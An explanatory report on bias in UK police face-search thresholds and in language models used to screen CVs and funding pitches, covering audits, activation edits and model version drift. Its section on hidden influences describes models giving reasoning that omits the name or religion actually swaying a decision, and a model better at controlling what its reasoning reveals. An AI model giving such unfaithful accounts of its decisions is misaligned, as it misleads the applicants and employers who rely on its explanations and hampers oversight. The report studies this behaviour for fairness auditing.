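In autumn 2024, British police chiefs raised the single threshold that their face searches use for everybody. This greatly reduced a disparity affecting women, young people and ethnic minorities, but it also removed most of the leads, so they reversed the change a month later. Since then, the police and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, have relied on trained staff to catch the software's mistakes.

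### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs that forces take of people they detain. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many of those people were never charged. Police search the images when they have a picture of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. They call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live recognition, in which cameras scan people as they pass. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports around 25,000 retrospective searches a month.

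An operator uploads the picture, and software from Cognitec compares the face with the stored images and scores each for similarity. It lists the best matches, leaving out any that score below the threshold. Without a threshold, it would return a list for every usable picture, however weak the resemblance. The operator looks through the list and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who should check it again and find other evidence before acting.

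A high threshold may leave out the right image when the person in the picture is in the database. If the person is not in the database, any match is wrong, and the false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return at least one match. The people wrongly listed usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so a high rate for pictures of Black women mainly casts suspicion on other Black women whose custody photographs the police hold.

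### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, whose *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the design. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The pictures included custody-style portraits, phone and camera shots, and selfies. They searched these pictures against about 180,000 real custody images, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

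With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The disparities appeared in the searches for people who were not in the database, and they depended heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
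| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The best-known figures are for a threshold of 0.80, where the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate also varied by age, from 0.1% for people aged 42 and over to between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger age groups.

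Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that at that setting the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. The gap is real, but the ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself, as happens when all the errors come from one person's pictures. One more or one fewer such person among the 82 white women would change the ratio greatly. At a threshold of 0.75, the ratio falls to about 12 but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 35, so the lower threshold is worse for Black women.

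The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. But the Home Office said that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in "over 99%" of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The bottom three rows of the table therefore show the relevant false positive rates, to the extent that results from laboratory pictures apply to police searches.

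Live searches probably produce more false positives than the test did, because the real database is about 105 times as large and each added image is another chance of a false match. If every comparison had the same independent risk of error, a false positive rate of 2.7% against 180,000 images would rise to about 94% against 19 million. The real increase should be smaller, since some faces produce many more false matches than others.

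The mix of people also differs from the test's. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, white men account for 69% of arrests across the three ethnic groups and Black women for 1%. If custody images follow that pattern, a white man's picture is compared with several hundred times as many white men as in the test, but a Black woman's with only about six times as many Black women. The gap between the groups may therefore be narrower in live use than in the laboratory's test. The laboratory also calculated who would be wrongly listed first if the pictures police search had the same demographic mix as arrests, using its own balanced database and a threshold of 0.70. Black women would make up 9% of the people wrongly listed first, despite appearing in only 1% of the pictures searched.

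### The threshold goes up and comes down again

According to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026), the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal police documents, report that police chiefs learned that September that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The chiefs' council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month. Jones says ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October, and the Home Office published it on 4 December.

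The police argued that the higher threshold had made the system much less useful. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey quote, it significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces said that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". A search only suggests someone to investigate, so on this view a wrong suggestion wastes some staff time, whereas a missing one may leave a rapist unidentified. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

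Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches waste police resources. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match, so a lack of reported wrongful arrests does not mean that nobody suffered.

### Missed suspects and false leads

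Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches with pictures as good as the laboratory's, and half the people in them are in the database. The laboratory's rates would give roughly these results:

| Threshold | Suspects found | Suspects missed | Searches giving only false leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 495 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.85 | 487 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 460 | 40 | 0 |

Moving from 0.80 to 0.85 removes nearly all the false leads at a cost of eight suspects. Going on to 0.90 removes one more false lead and loses another 27 suspects. The stricter setting also creates a new disparity, because at 0.90 the software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. Someone whom the software misses comes to no harm from it, but the victim of the crime may. At 0.85 the rates for Black and white people were almost equal, at about 97%. (Separate thresholds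 for each group are hardly practical here, since the police don't know who is in the picture.)

The live results were very different from these laboratory figures, which make 0.85 look like an easy choice. In the laboratory, even a rise from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of the correct matches. In live use, the share of searches returning any match fell by three-quarters. One explanation is that most of the lists that disappeared had contained only wrong people. The other is that pictures from real crimes are so poor that even correct matches score low, and the higher threshold removed many of them. The test pictures were mostly sharp, with the face in full view, and the laboratory warns that the right threshold may depend on image quality.

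Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The critics' argument depends mostly on the first and the police's on the second, but the published figures don't separate them. Forces could do so by rerunning, at both thresholds, old searches in which investigators later identified the person. Without that comparison, the fall from 56% to 14% shows that officers got fewer suggestions, but not how many correct ones they lost.

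### Can reviewers remove the bias?

The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer must visually assess every potential match, and that officers "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry". It also says the police are confident that these practices protect the public from the bias. The laboratory's evaluation left out human review, so it did not test this claim.

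Reviewers could prevent most of the harm without removing the disparity. If they wrongly accepted one in ten false matches, whatever the person's ethnicity or sex, the share of searches ending in a wrong suspect at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for pictures of Black women, and from 0.1% to 0.01% for pictures of white women. The ratio between the two rates would not change. To equalise the rates, reviewers would have to be far better at spotting false matches for Black women than for white women. The second check may add less than the first, because the investigating officer knows that a trained operator has already accepted the match.

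In December 2025 the government said it had asked the police inspectorate to examine these searches, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the findings from the Guardian. Some investigators "didn't know that [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some made too few further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.

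These findings contradict the word "always" in the Home Office's account, but they do not show how often the checks fail or whether they fail more often for some groups. The inspectors also found that police do not always record their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. This makes the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring, because a force can't trace a mistake to an unrecorded search. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that people could become suspects without ever learning why.

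CaraComp also gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match for reviewers to judge. This is higher than the 56% that caused the argument in 2024, but the two figures may not cover the same databases, so the difference does not prove that anyone lowered the threshold.

### Experiments on people who oversee biased systems

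Controlled experiments can show what the inspection could not, because the researchers know which recommendations are biased. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran one for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

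In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with racially neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and job status. This helped somewhat but fell far short of cancelling the AI's effect.

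Human reviewers should find it easier to catch errors in police face searches than in hiring or lending. A face match is either right or wrong, and an alibi or a phone record can disprove a wrong one, whereas there is often no clearly right candidate for a job, so a reviewer has little reason to overrule a plausible recommendation. An operator can also reject every face on the list, while someone filling a vacancy usually has to choose somebody.

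The police reviewer's task is harder than a recruiter's in another way. A recruiter might notice an AI repeatedly preferring white candidates, but a police reviewer sees one list at a time, and a false match caused by the software's weakness with Black women's faces looks the same as any other resemblance. The faces on the list are also unusually hard to reject by eye, because the software picked them out of millions for their resemblance to the person in the picture.

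*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports an older experiment that is closer to what the operators do. Participants checked lists of faces that software had selected from a large passport database, and they made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

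This suggests that ordinary training and daily practice may not be enough, and that the police should know whether their operators perform more like the officers or the examiners. The study measured accuracy but not whether errors fell unequally on ethnic groups. The hiring and lending experiments are good evidence that human review doesn't automatically remove bias, but they can't show the error rate for police searches. The police could measure that rate by mixing searches with known answers into operators' normal work and comparing how often operators accept a wrong face from each group.

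### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia, and the laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) gives 3,981 as the lowest score for a correct match and 3,051 as the highest for a wrong one. (Idemia's scores run on a different scale from Cognitec's.) With any threshold between those two numbers, the software found every person who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not, so it made no errors and therefore showed no disparity.

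Outside that range, disparities reappeared in Idemia's results, though they were smaller than Cognitec's. When the researchers lowered the threshold until 2% of searches gave a false positive, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. Cognitec's software, at an overall rate of 2.7%, had produced rates of 9.9% and 0.1% for the same groups. The differences between ethnic groups in Idemia's false positives were not statistically significant. When the researchers instead raised the threshold until Idemia's software found only 95% of the people in the database, it found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people. The higher rate for Asian people was statistically significant.

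Live searches may not have an error-free setting. A database of 19 million images is likely to contain wrong matches that score above 3,051, and blurred pictures will lower the scores of some correct matches below 3,981. The scores of wrong and correct matches may then overlap, and police would again have to choose between missed suspects and false leads. The sample was also small. If one Black woman in 20 had a face that produced false matches, a sample of 60 Black women would include none of them about 5% of the time.

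In November 2026 the Home Office described the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", a stronger claim than the laboratory made. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test was more careful, saying that the algorithm has settings with no significant variation between groups. It also promised monitoring of the service in use, but left the police to consider any change to the national settings.

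Police forces are not yet using it routinely. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to become operational in 2026, but by November 2026 the department was promising that forces could start introducing it "from next year". Updating the existing software might have been a quicker partial remedy. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when 5.9 was current, and that the company says its later upgrades significantly reduced bias. The laboratory tested only version 5.5, so the only support for that claim is the company's own statement.

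### The regulator finds out last

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office received the first findings. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Keaney asked the Home Office for urgent clarification.

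The Home Office could have shared the draft findings with the regulator in confidence, even if it reasonably wanted to check them before publication. Jones says that it explored them with the laboratory and discussed the risks with policing experts. The findings were hardly too uncertain to share by September 2024, when the police took them seriously enough to change a national setting. The ICO waited another seven months after the final report arrived.

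The delay in publishing the test results affected other decisions. In 2025, before the results were published, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Several police and crime commissioners, who oversee the forces locally, said in a joint statement through their association (APCC, 2025) that they knew of no individual who had been harmed, but they put this down more to luck than to design.

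Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the ICO has since audited five police forces and found weaker compliance in retrospective searches than in live ones.

### The government's plans

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectorate reported, the government announced new legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using a technology. Police technology would need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a legal code of practice would set standards for every force. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), its response to a public consultation, adds that the watchdog would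 take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. Fussey told the Guardian that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny of AI systems, as the EU AI Act will for high-risk systems.

Compulsory testing would not have prevented what happened in 2024. The Home Office had already commissioned an independent test, the test found the bias, and police chiefs knew of a setting that reduced it. They then decided, without telling the regulator or the public, that the setting lost too many leads. The November announcement does not mention a duty to report test results to the watchdog or to publish the threshold in use. Had that duty existed, an outside body could have questioned the reversal when it happened, instead of more than a year later.

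## Language models that judge people: hidden influences and changing versions

Some employers use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read CVs and recommend whom to interview. A language model takes in free text, so a name, a pronoun or a university can sway its recommendation even if nobody planned for it. Most of these employers rent the model over the internet from a provider, which can change or replace it at any time.

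### Changing only the name

To find out whether a name affects a decision, testers submit the same application twice, changing only the name. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made this method well known in 2004 by answering American job advertisements with invented CVs. CVs with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical CVs with typically Black names.

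Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs for each. A pair reveals a bias only if the model accepts one candidate and rejects the other. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets through, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and N the total number of pairs, then:

gap = (b − c) / N

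For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap was therefore 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. To check whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the result is 509²/1,396, or about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, two of them only weakly, and four showed no significant gap. OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, favoured Black names by 0.6 points in 2024 (GPT-4o-mini), and showed no significant gap in 2026 (GPT-5.4-mini). Other kinds of hiring software may still favour White names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit in which CV search tools favoured White names in 85%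 of comparisons.

The results depend on how well the testers match the pairs. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, note that a language model asked to write both versions of a CV may change the qualifications along with the name. They have the model write a neutral CV first and add the cue afterwards. They also include unqualified candidates, because bias can favour them as well as hold back qualified ones. Even well-matched pairs miss bias linked to anything the testers did not vary, such as differences in writing style between groups.

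### When instructions against bias stopped working

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked under conditions closer to real hiring. They used three leading commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four with downloadable weights (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Each model read real CVs from IT workers, with names and pronouns that signalled race and sex. The prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a long statement on equal treatment.

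The models treated the groups almost equally when the prompt contained little else. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

| Prompt | Models | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Four downloadable models | About 2 points or less |
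| Details about Meta | Mistral Small 24B | 11 points, favouring Black candidates |
| Details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | Three commercial models | 6–9 points, favouring Black candidates |
| Details about Meta, reasoning before the answer | Three commercial models | None measurable |
| Same, plus "top 10%" rule | Commercial models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet replacing Claude 4 | Gap returned |

These figures are averages over the four instructions. The largest average gap was 12 points, but the gap reached 15 for some combinations of model, prompt and instruction. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gaps between the sexes were generally smaller.

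The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's statements about diversity, which they had suspected were responsible. Details about another company, Palantir, had a similar effect. They concluded that the parts of a prompt interact unpredictably, so an instruction that works in one prompt may fail in another.

The models' acceptance rates may offer a further explanation, which the researchers did not test. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one, while Gemma-2 accepted 95% and 80%. A slight preference rarely changes the outcome when a model accepts nearly everyone, but it can decide more cases when the model is more selective, because more candidates are borderline. The simple tests may therefore have hidden some of the preference that the instructions seemed to remove. An employer who plans to interview one applicant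 in ten should test the model at that selection rate.

The realistic prompts were still simpler than real hiring. They usually lacked a detailed job description, and the study compared only Black candidates with White candidates and women with men.

### Reasons that left out the name

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but an employer who reads it may not be able to spot discrimination. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three commercial models for words about race or sex, and also had GPT-4o review it. They found no case in which a model gave either as a reason, even in settings where its decisions were clearly unequal.

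They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where Black and female candidates had interview rates 10 to 11 points higher. For 63 CVs, changing only the name and pronoun changed the decision, yet the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex. One CV described a long career in military IT. The model called the candidate's skills transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but treated the same background as a weakness and rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker. If the employer passed those reasons on to him, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, because it would leave out the influence of the name and pronoun.

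A later study found that models sometimes mention such factors. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same set of CVs. They had a language model read a few applications and suggest which factors might matter, rather than choosing the factors themselves. Their software then added or removed each factor and compared the decisions. It reported a hidden influence only if the effect was statistically significant and the tested model cited the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

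In hiring, the hidden influences had effects of about 3 to 5 points and again favoured women and Black candidates. The search also found that one model preferred candidates with better Spanish, a factor nobody had proposed beforehand. But in many other tests, the software discarded a factor because the model cited it too often. The researchers counted a response as citing a factor even if it dismissed the factor as irrelevant, so a citation did not necessarily mean the model had admitted being influenced.

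They found the same problem in lending. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

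Visible reasoning also became a weaker guide in some respects during 2026. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model was better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning shows, and on moral questions it was less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that a user's suggestion had influenced it. In the same report, monitors did about equally well on the two models overall.

### Editing the model while it runs

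Since neither instructions nor written reasons were reliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the downloadable models from using race and sex. As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in space. The points for texts about Black candidates tend to differ from those for texts about White candidates in a consistent direction, and the same is true for women and men.

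To find the direction for race, the researchers ran short invented scenarios through the model and averaged the activations for each group. Call the averages m₁ and m₂. They subtracted one from the other, divided each number by its usual spread s so that highly variable ones did not dominate, and scaled the result to a length of one:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

u = d / |d|

The position of any activation v along this direction is v·u, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The neutral position b is halfway between the positions of the two averages:

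b = ½ (m₁·u + m₂·u)

While the model reads a real CV, the edit moves every activation to the neutral position and leaves the rest of it unchanged:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

The edit does this for race and sex together, at every layer and for every word fragment.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the averages are (6, 8) for White candidates and (3, 4) for Black candidates, and both numbers have a spread of 1. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at positions 10 and 5 along this direction, and the neutral position is their midpoint, 7.5.

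Now the model reads one CV under two names. The activation is (10, 5) with the White name and (7, 1) with the Black name.

| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (10, 5) | (7, 1) |
| Position along u | 10 | 5 |
| Distance from neutral | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Amount subtracted | (1.5, 2) | (−1.5, −2) |
| Edited activation | (8.5, 3) | (8.5, 3) |

After the edit, the model uses the same numbers for both candidates. A simpler method sets the position to zero, which would also make the activations equal, at (4, −3). But that point is far from both original activations, and a model may handle unfamiliar values badly. When Karvonen and Marks tried the simpler method, it severely impaired the Gemma-3 models. In a real model, the two activations will not differ in exactly one direction, so some of the influence can survive.

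### How well the edit worked

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It worked on real CVs, although the researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios. Removing names from applications would not remove clues to race such as an alumni group at a historically Black university, like Howard, or a mostly White one, like Georgetown, but the edit worked in those cases too.

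The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to measure how much ability the models lost. Scores fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 for the smaller one.

The smaller Gemma-3 also accepted many more people after the edit, with its acceptance rate rising from 53.5% to 67% in the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but the edit probably also changed something else about how this model judged candidates. The largest average gap the study reports is 12 points. If the model had gaps that large by both race and sex, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would lift the overall rate by only about 12 points, less than the 13.5 observed. An employer should therefore check which candidates are accepted after such an edit, as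 well as whether the groups' acceptance rates are equal.

Only someone with access to the model's internals can apply the edit. An employer has that access with a downloaded model, but only the provider has it for GPT-4o or Claude, and the researchers did not test the edit on any commercial model. The evidence that such edits work in general is also mixed. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who used a different technique on two small models. That technique reduced racial bias by about half and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. Arcuschin and colleagues later ran tests that support the finding that models favour women and Black candidates, but they did not test the edit.

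### The same model name a year later

Any test or correction applies to the model as it was at the time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how long an audit's results remain valid, using models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. Each model played a venture investor and decided whether to fund a start-up and how many euros to invest. The pitch stayed the same across 216 founder profiles, which varied in name, sex and university. Each model judged every profile 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 model calls in total.

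Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini requested the same dated version and used identical prompts. The table shows several effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations.

| Founder's characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university, compared with non-elite | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
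| Woman, compared with man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name, compared with White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of the study's nine effects found that the pattern had changed over the year (p = 0.005). But no single change was significant once Facchini corrected for the number of tests and treated the names, not the individual answers, as the sample. Only six of the 36 names were French, so one or two unusual names could account for much of the apparent change in the French result.

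The cause is also uncertain. The 2025 responses do not include the name of the model that produced them, so Facchini relied on the saved code to identify it. GPT-4.1's results barely changed between September and October 2026, which suggests that they are fairly stable from one run to the next. But over the same five weeks, the advantage that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave to elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88. Since Facchini repeated each run only once, the rise could be due to changes the provider made or to ordinary variation. Either would be a problem for an auditor, because a change to the model would make the old figure out of date, and ordinary variation this large would mean that a single audit is not precise enough.

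### Successors with a different bias

The bias also changed form in some newer versions of the models. DeepSeek's V3.1 funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and V4 funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite graduates' advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the new model was fairer.

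Taken together, the effects differed between old and new models for all four providers, but the change in the elite advantage was statistically robust only for DeepSeek. For three providers, including DeepSeek, Facchini compared a 2025 run of the old model with a 2026 run of the new one, so part of the difference may be due to the time between runs.

A preference for elite graduates is not illegal discrimination, and an investor might be able to justify it. Facchini used it because it was large enough to track. Elite graduates had an advantage in all 16 runs of the main pitch, as did women. Facchini argues that a whole class of models shares such biases, while an audit's results apply only to one model on one date.

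### What an audit certificate is worth

Under New York City's hiring law, a bias audit is valid for up to a year. If Facchini's four original models had been hiring tools with audit certificates from September 2025, three would have become unavailable by June 2026, before their certificates expired. OpenAI plans to shut down the fourth, GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027.

The providers promised little warning of changes to their models. OpenAI and Mistral state that they normally give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but each gave three months for the models in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Google states no minimum for its stable models. In October 2026 it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in a changelog. A customer who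 saw only the model's answers would not notice the announcement. No contract that Facchini examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

Facchini proposes that auditors test a provider's successive models as a group, because a bias they share persists when one model replaces another. Such an audit would have predicted the direction of the preference for elite graduates but not its size, which changed between models. Standards such as the four-fifths rule depend on the size of a disparity. Gao and colleagues compared OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, for race, even the direction is unreliable. Employers can use a group audit to learn what to look for, but they would still have to test the model they use.

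Another proposal is for every response to include the exact model version that produced it. That would have exposed Google's substitution, and it would help an employer match a complaint to the right model. It would not have revealed the change in Claude Fable 5.1, because the recorded version was the same in both runs. Facchini accepts that a fixed version name is necessary but not enough.

Facchini also wants organisations to repeat the audit whenever a provider announces a retirement, a redirect or a new version. Those are sensible triggers, but some changes have no announced date. OpenAI says it alters the infrastructure behind its models a few times a year and that this can change a model's answers. An employer therefore needs regular tests as well. It could save a fixed set of paired applications, run them several times at the start to see how much the results vary by chance, and repeat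 them every month with the same prompt. It should track both who is shortlisted and how candidates rank. In an example by Yashwant and colleagues, the shortlists stayed within the limits while a measure of movement in the ranking was borderline.

This leaves most of the testing to the employer, which seems right as long as the provider has to give notice of changes. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends a similar division. Providers would study how their development choices affect fairness, and the organisations that use the models would test them in context, because they are closer to the people affected. The paper warns that researchers still know little about how a provider's choices affect fairness in a particular use.

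An employer that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers avoids most of these difficulties. The model changes only when the employer changes it, and the employer can edit the model's activations. But the employer must find the activation directions for race and sex again whenever it switches models.

### Measuring bias in private conversations

Tests with invented applicants do not show how a chatbot treats its own users. The provider has their conversations, but these are private, and users rarely state their ethnicity. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI approached the problem. ChatGPT sometimes remembers a user's name, so the researchers took the first messages of real conversations and generated new answers as if users with different names had sent them. They had 1.1 million English messages from paying users, with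 personal details removed.

A language model then compared the answers, so people would not have to read private conversations. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Human raters checked its judgements using public conversations, and OpenAI published only overall figures from the private ones.

A chatbot's answers vary, so some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance. Suppose it recommends nursing or medicine with equal probability, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, Mary will get nursing and John medicine, and in another 25% the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

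net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

Here the net rate is zero. If Mary got nursing 60% of the time and John 40%, it would be (0.6 × 0.6) − (0.4 × 0.4), or 20%.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% across ordinary messages. It was higher when users asked for a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo and under 1% for the other models. The grading model agreed closely with human raters on gender but less closely on race, so the racial results are less reliable. The method also measures only the effect of a name, so it will not reveal whether a chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a certain dialect.

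OpenAI still runs a narrower version of this test. For GPT-5.6, it used just over 600 prompts and compared only male and female names. It had chosen prompts that often produced biased answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and it divided the score by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. This is a quick way to compare models, but a new model may give biased answers to different prompts, and dividing by ten may not give an accurate estimate for it. OpenAI gives the result only as a chart.

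OpenAI does use real conversations for other checks. It used user messages stripped of identifying details to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found political bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses in a separate study. It could presumably repeat the study of names on recent conversations.

LinkedIn has a system in service that measures racial disparities among its actual users, though in recommendations and search rankings, not chat. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, explain that only about 6% of its American members have stated their ethnicity. For the rest, LinkedIn estimates probabilities from surname and location, as Meta does for housing advertisements. LinkedIn does not assign any member to a single group. It uses the probabilities as weights:

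group average = Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that member i belongs to the group, and yᵢ is the outcome, such as how well the system ranked that person. Someone with a 72% chance of being Black and a 24% chance of being White has a weight of 0.72 in the Black average and 0.24 in the White average.

Two teams share the calculation so that neither sees all the data. The product team encrypts the outcomes and sends them to the fairness team, which holds the probabilities. The fairness team can weight and add up the encrypted outcomes without being able to read them. It returns the totals, and the product team decrypts only those. LinkedIn deletes the data on individual members afterwards.

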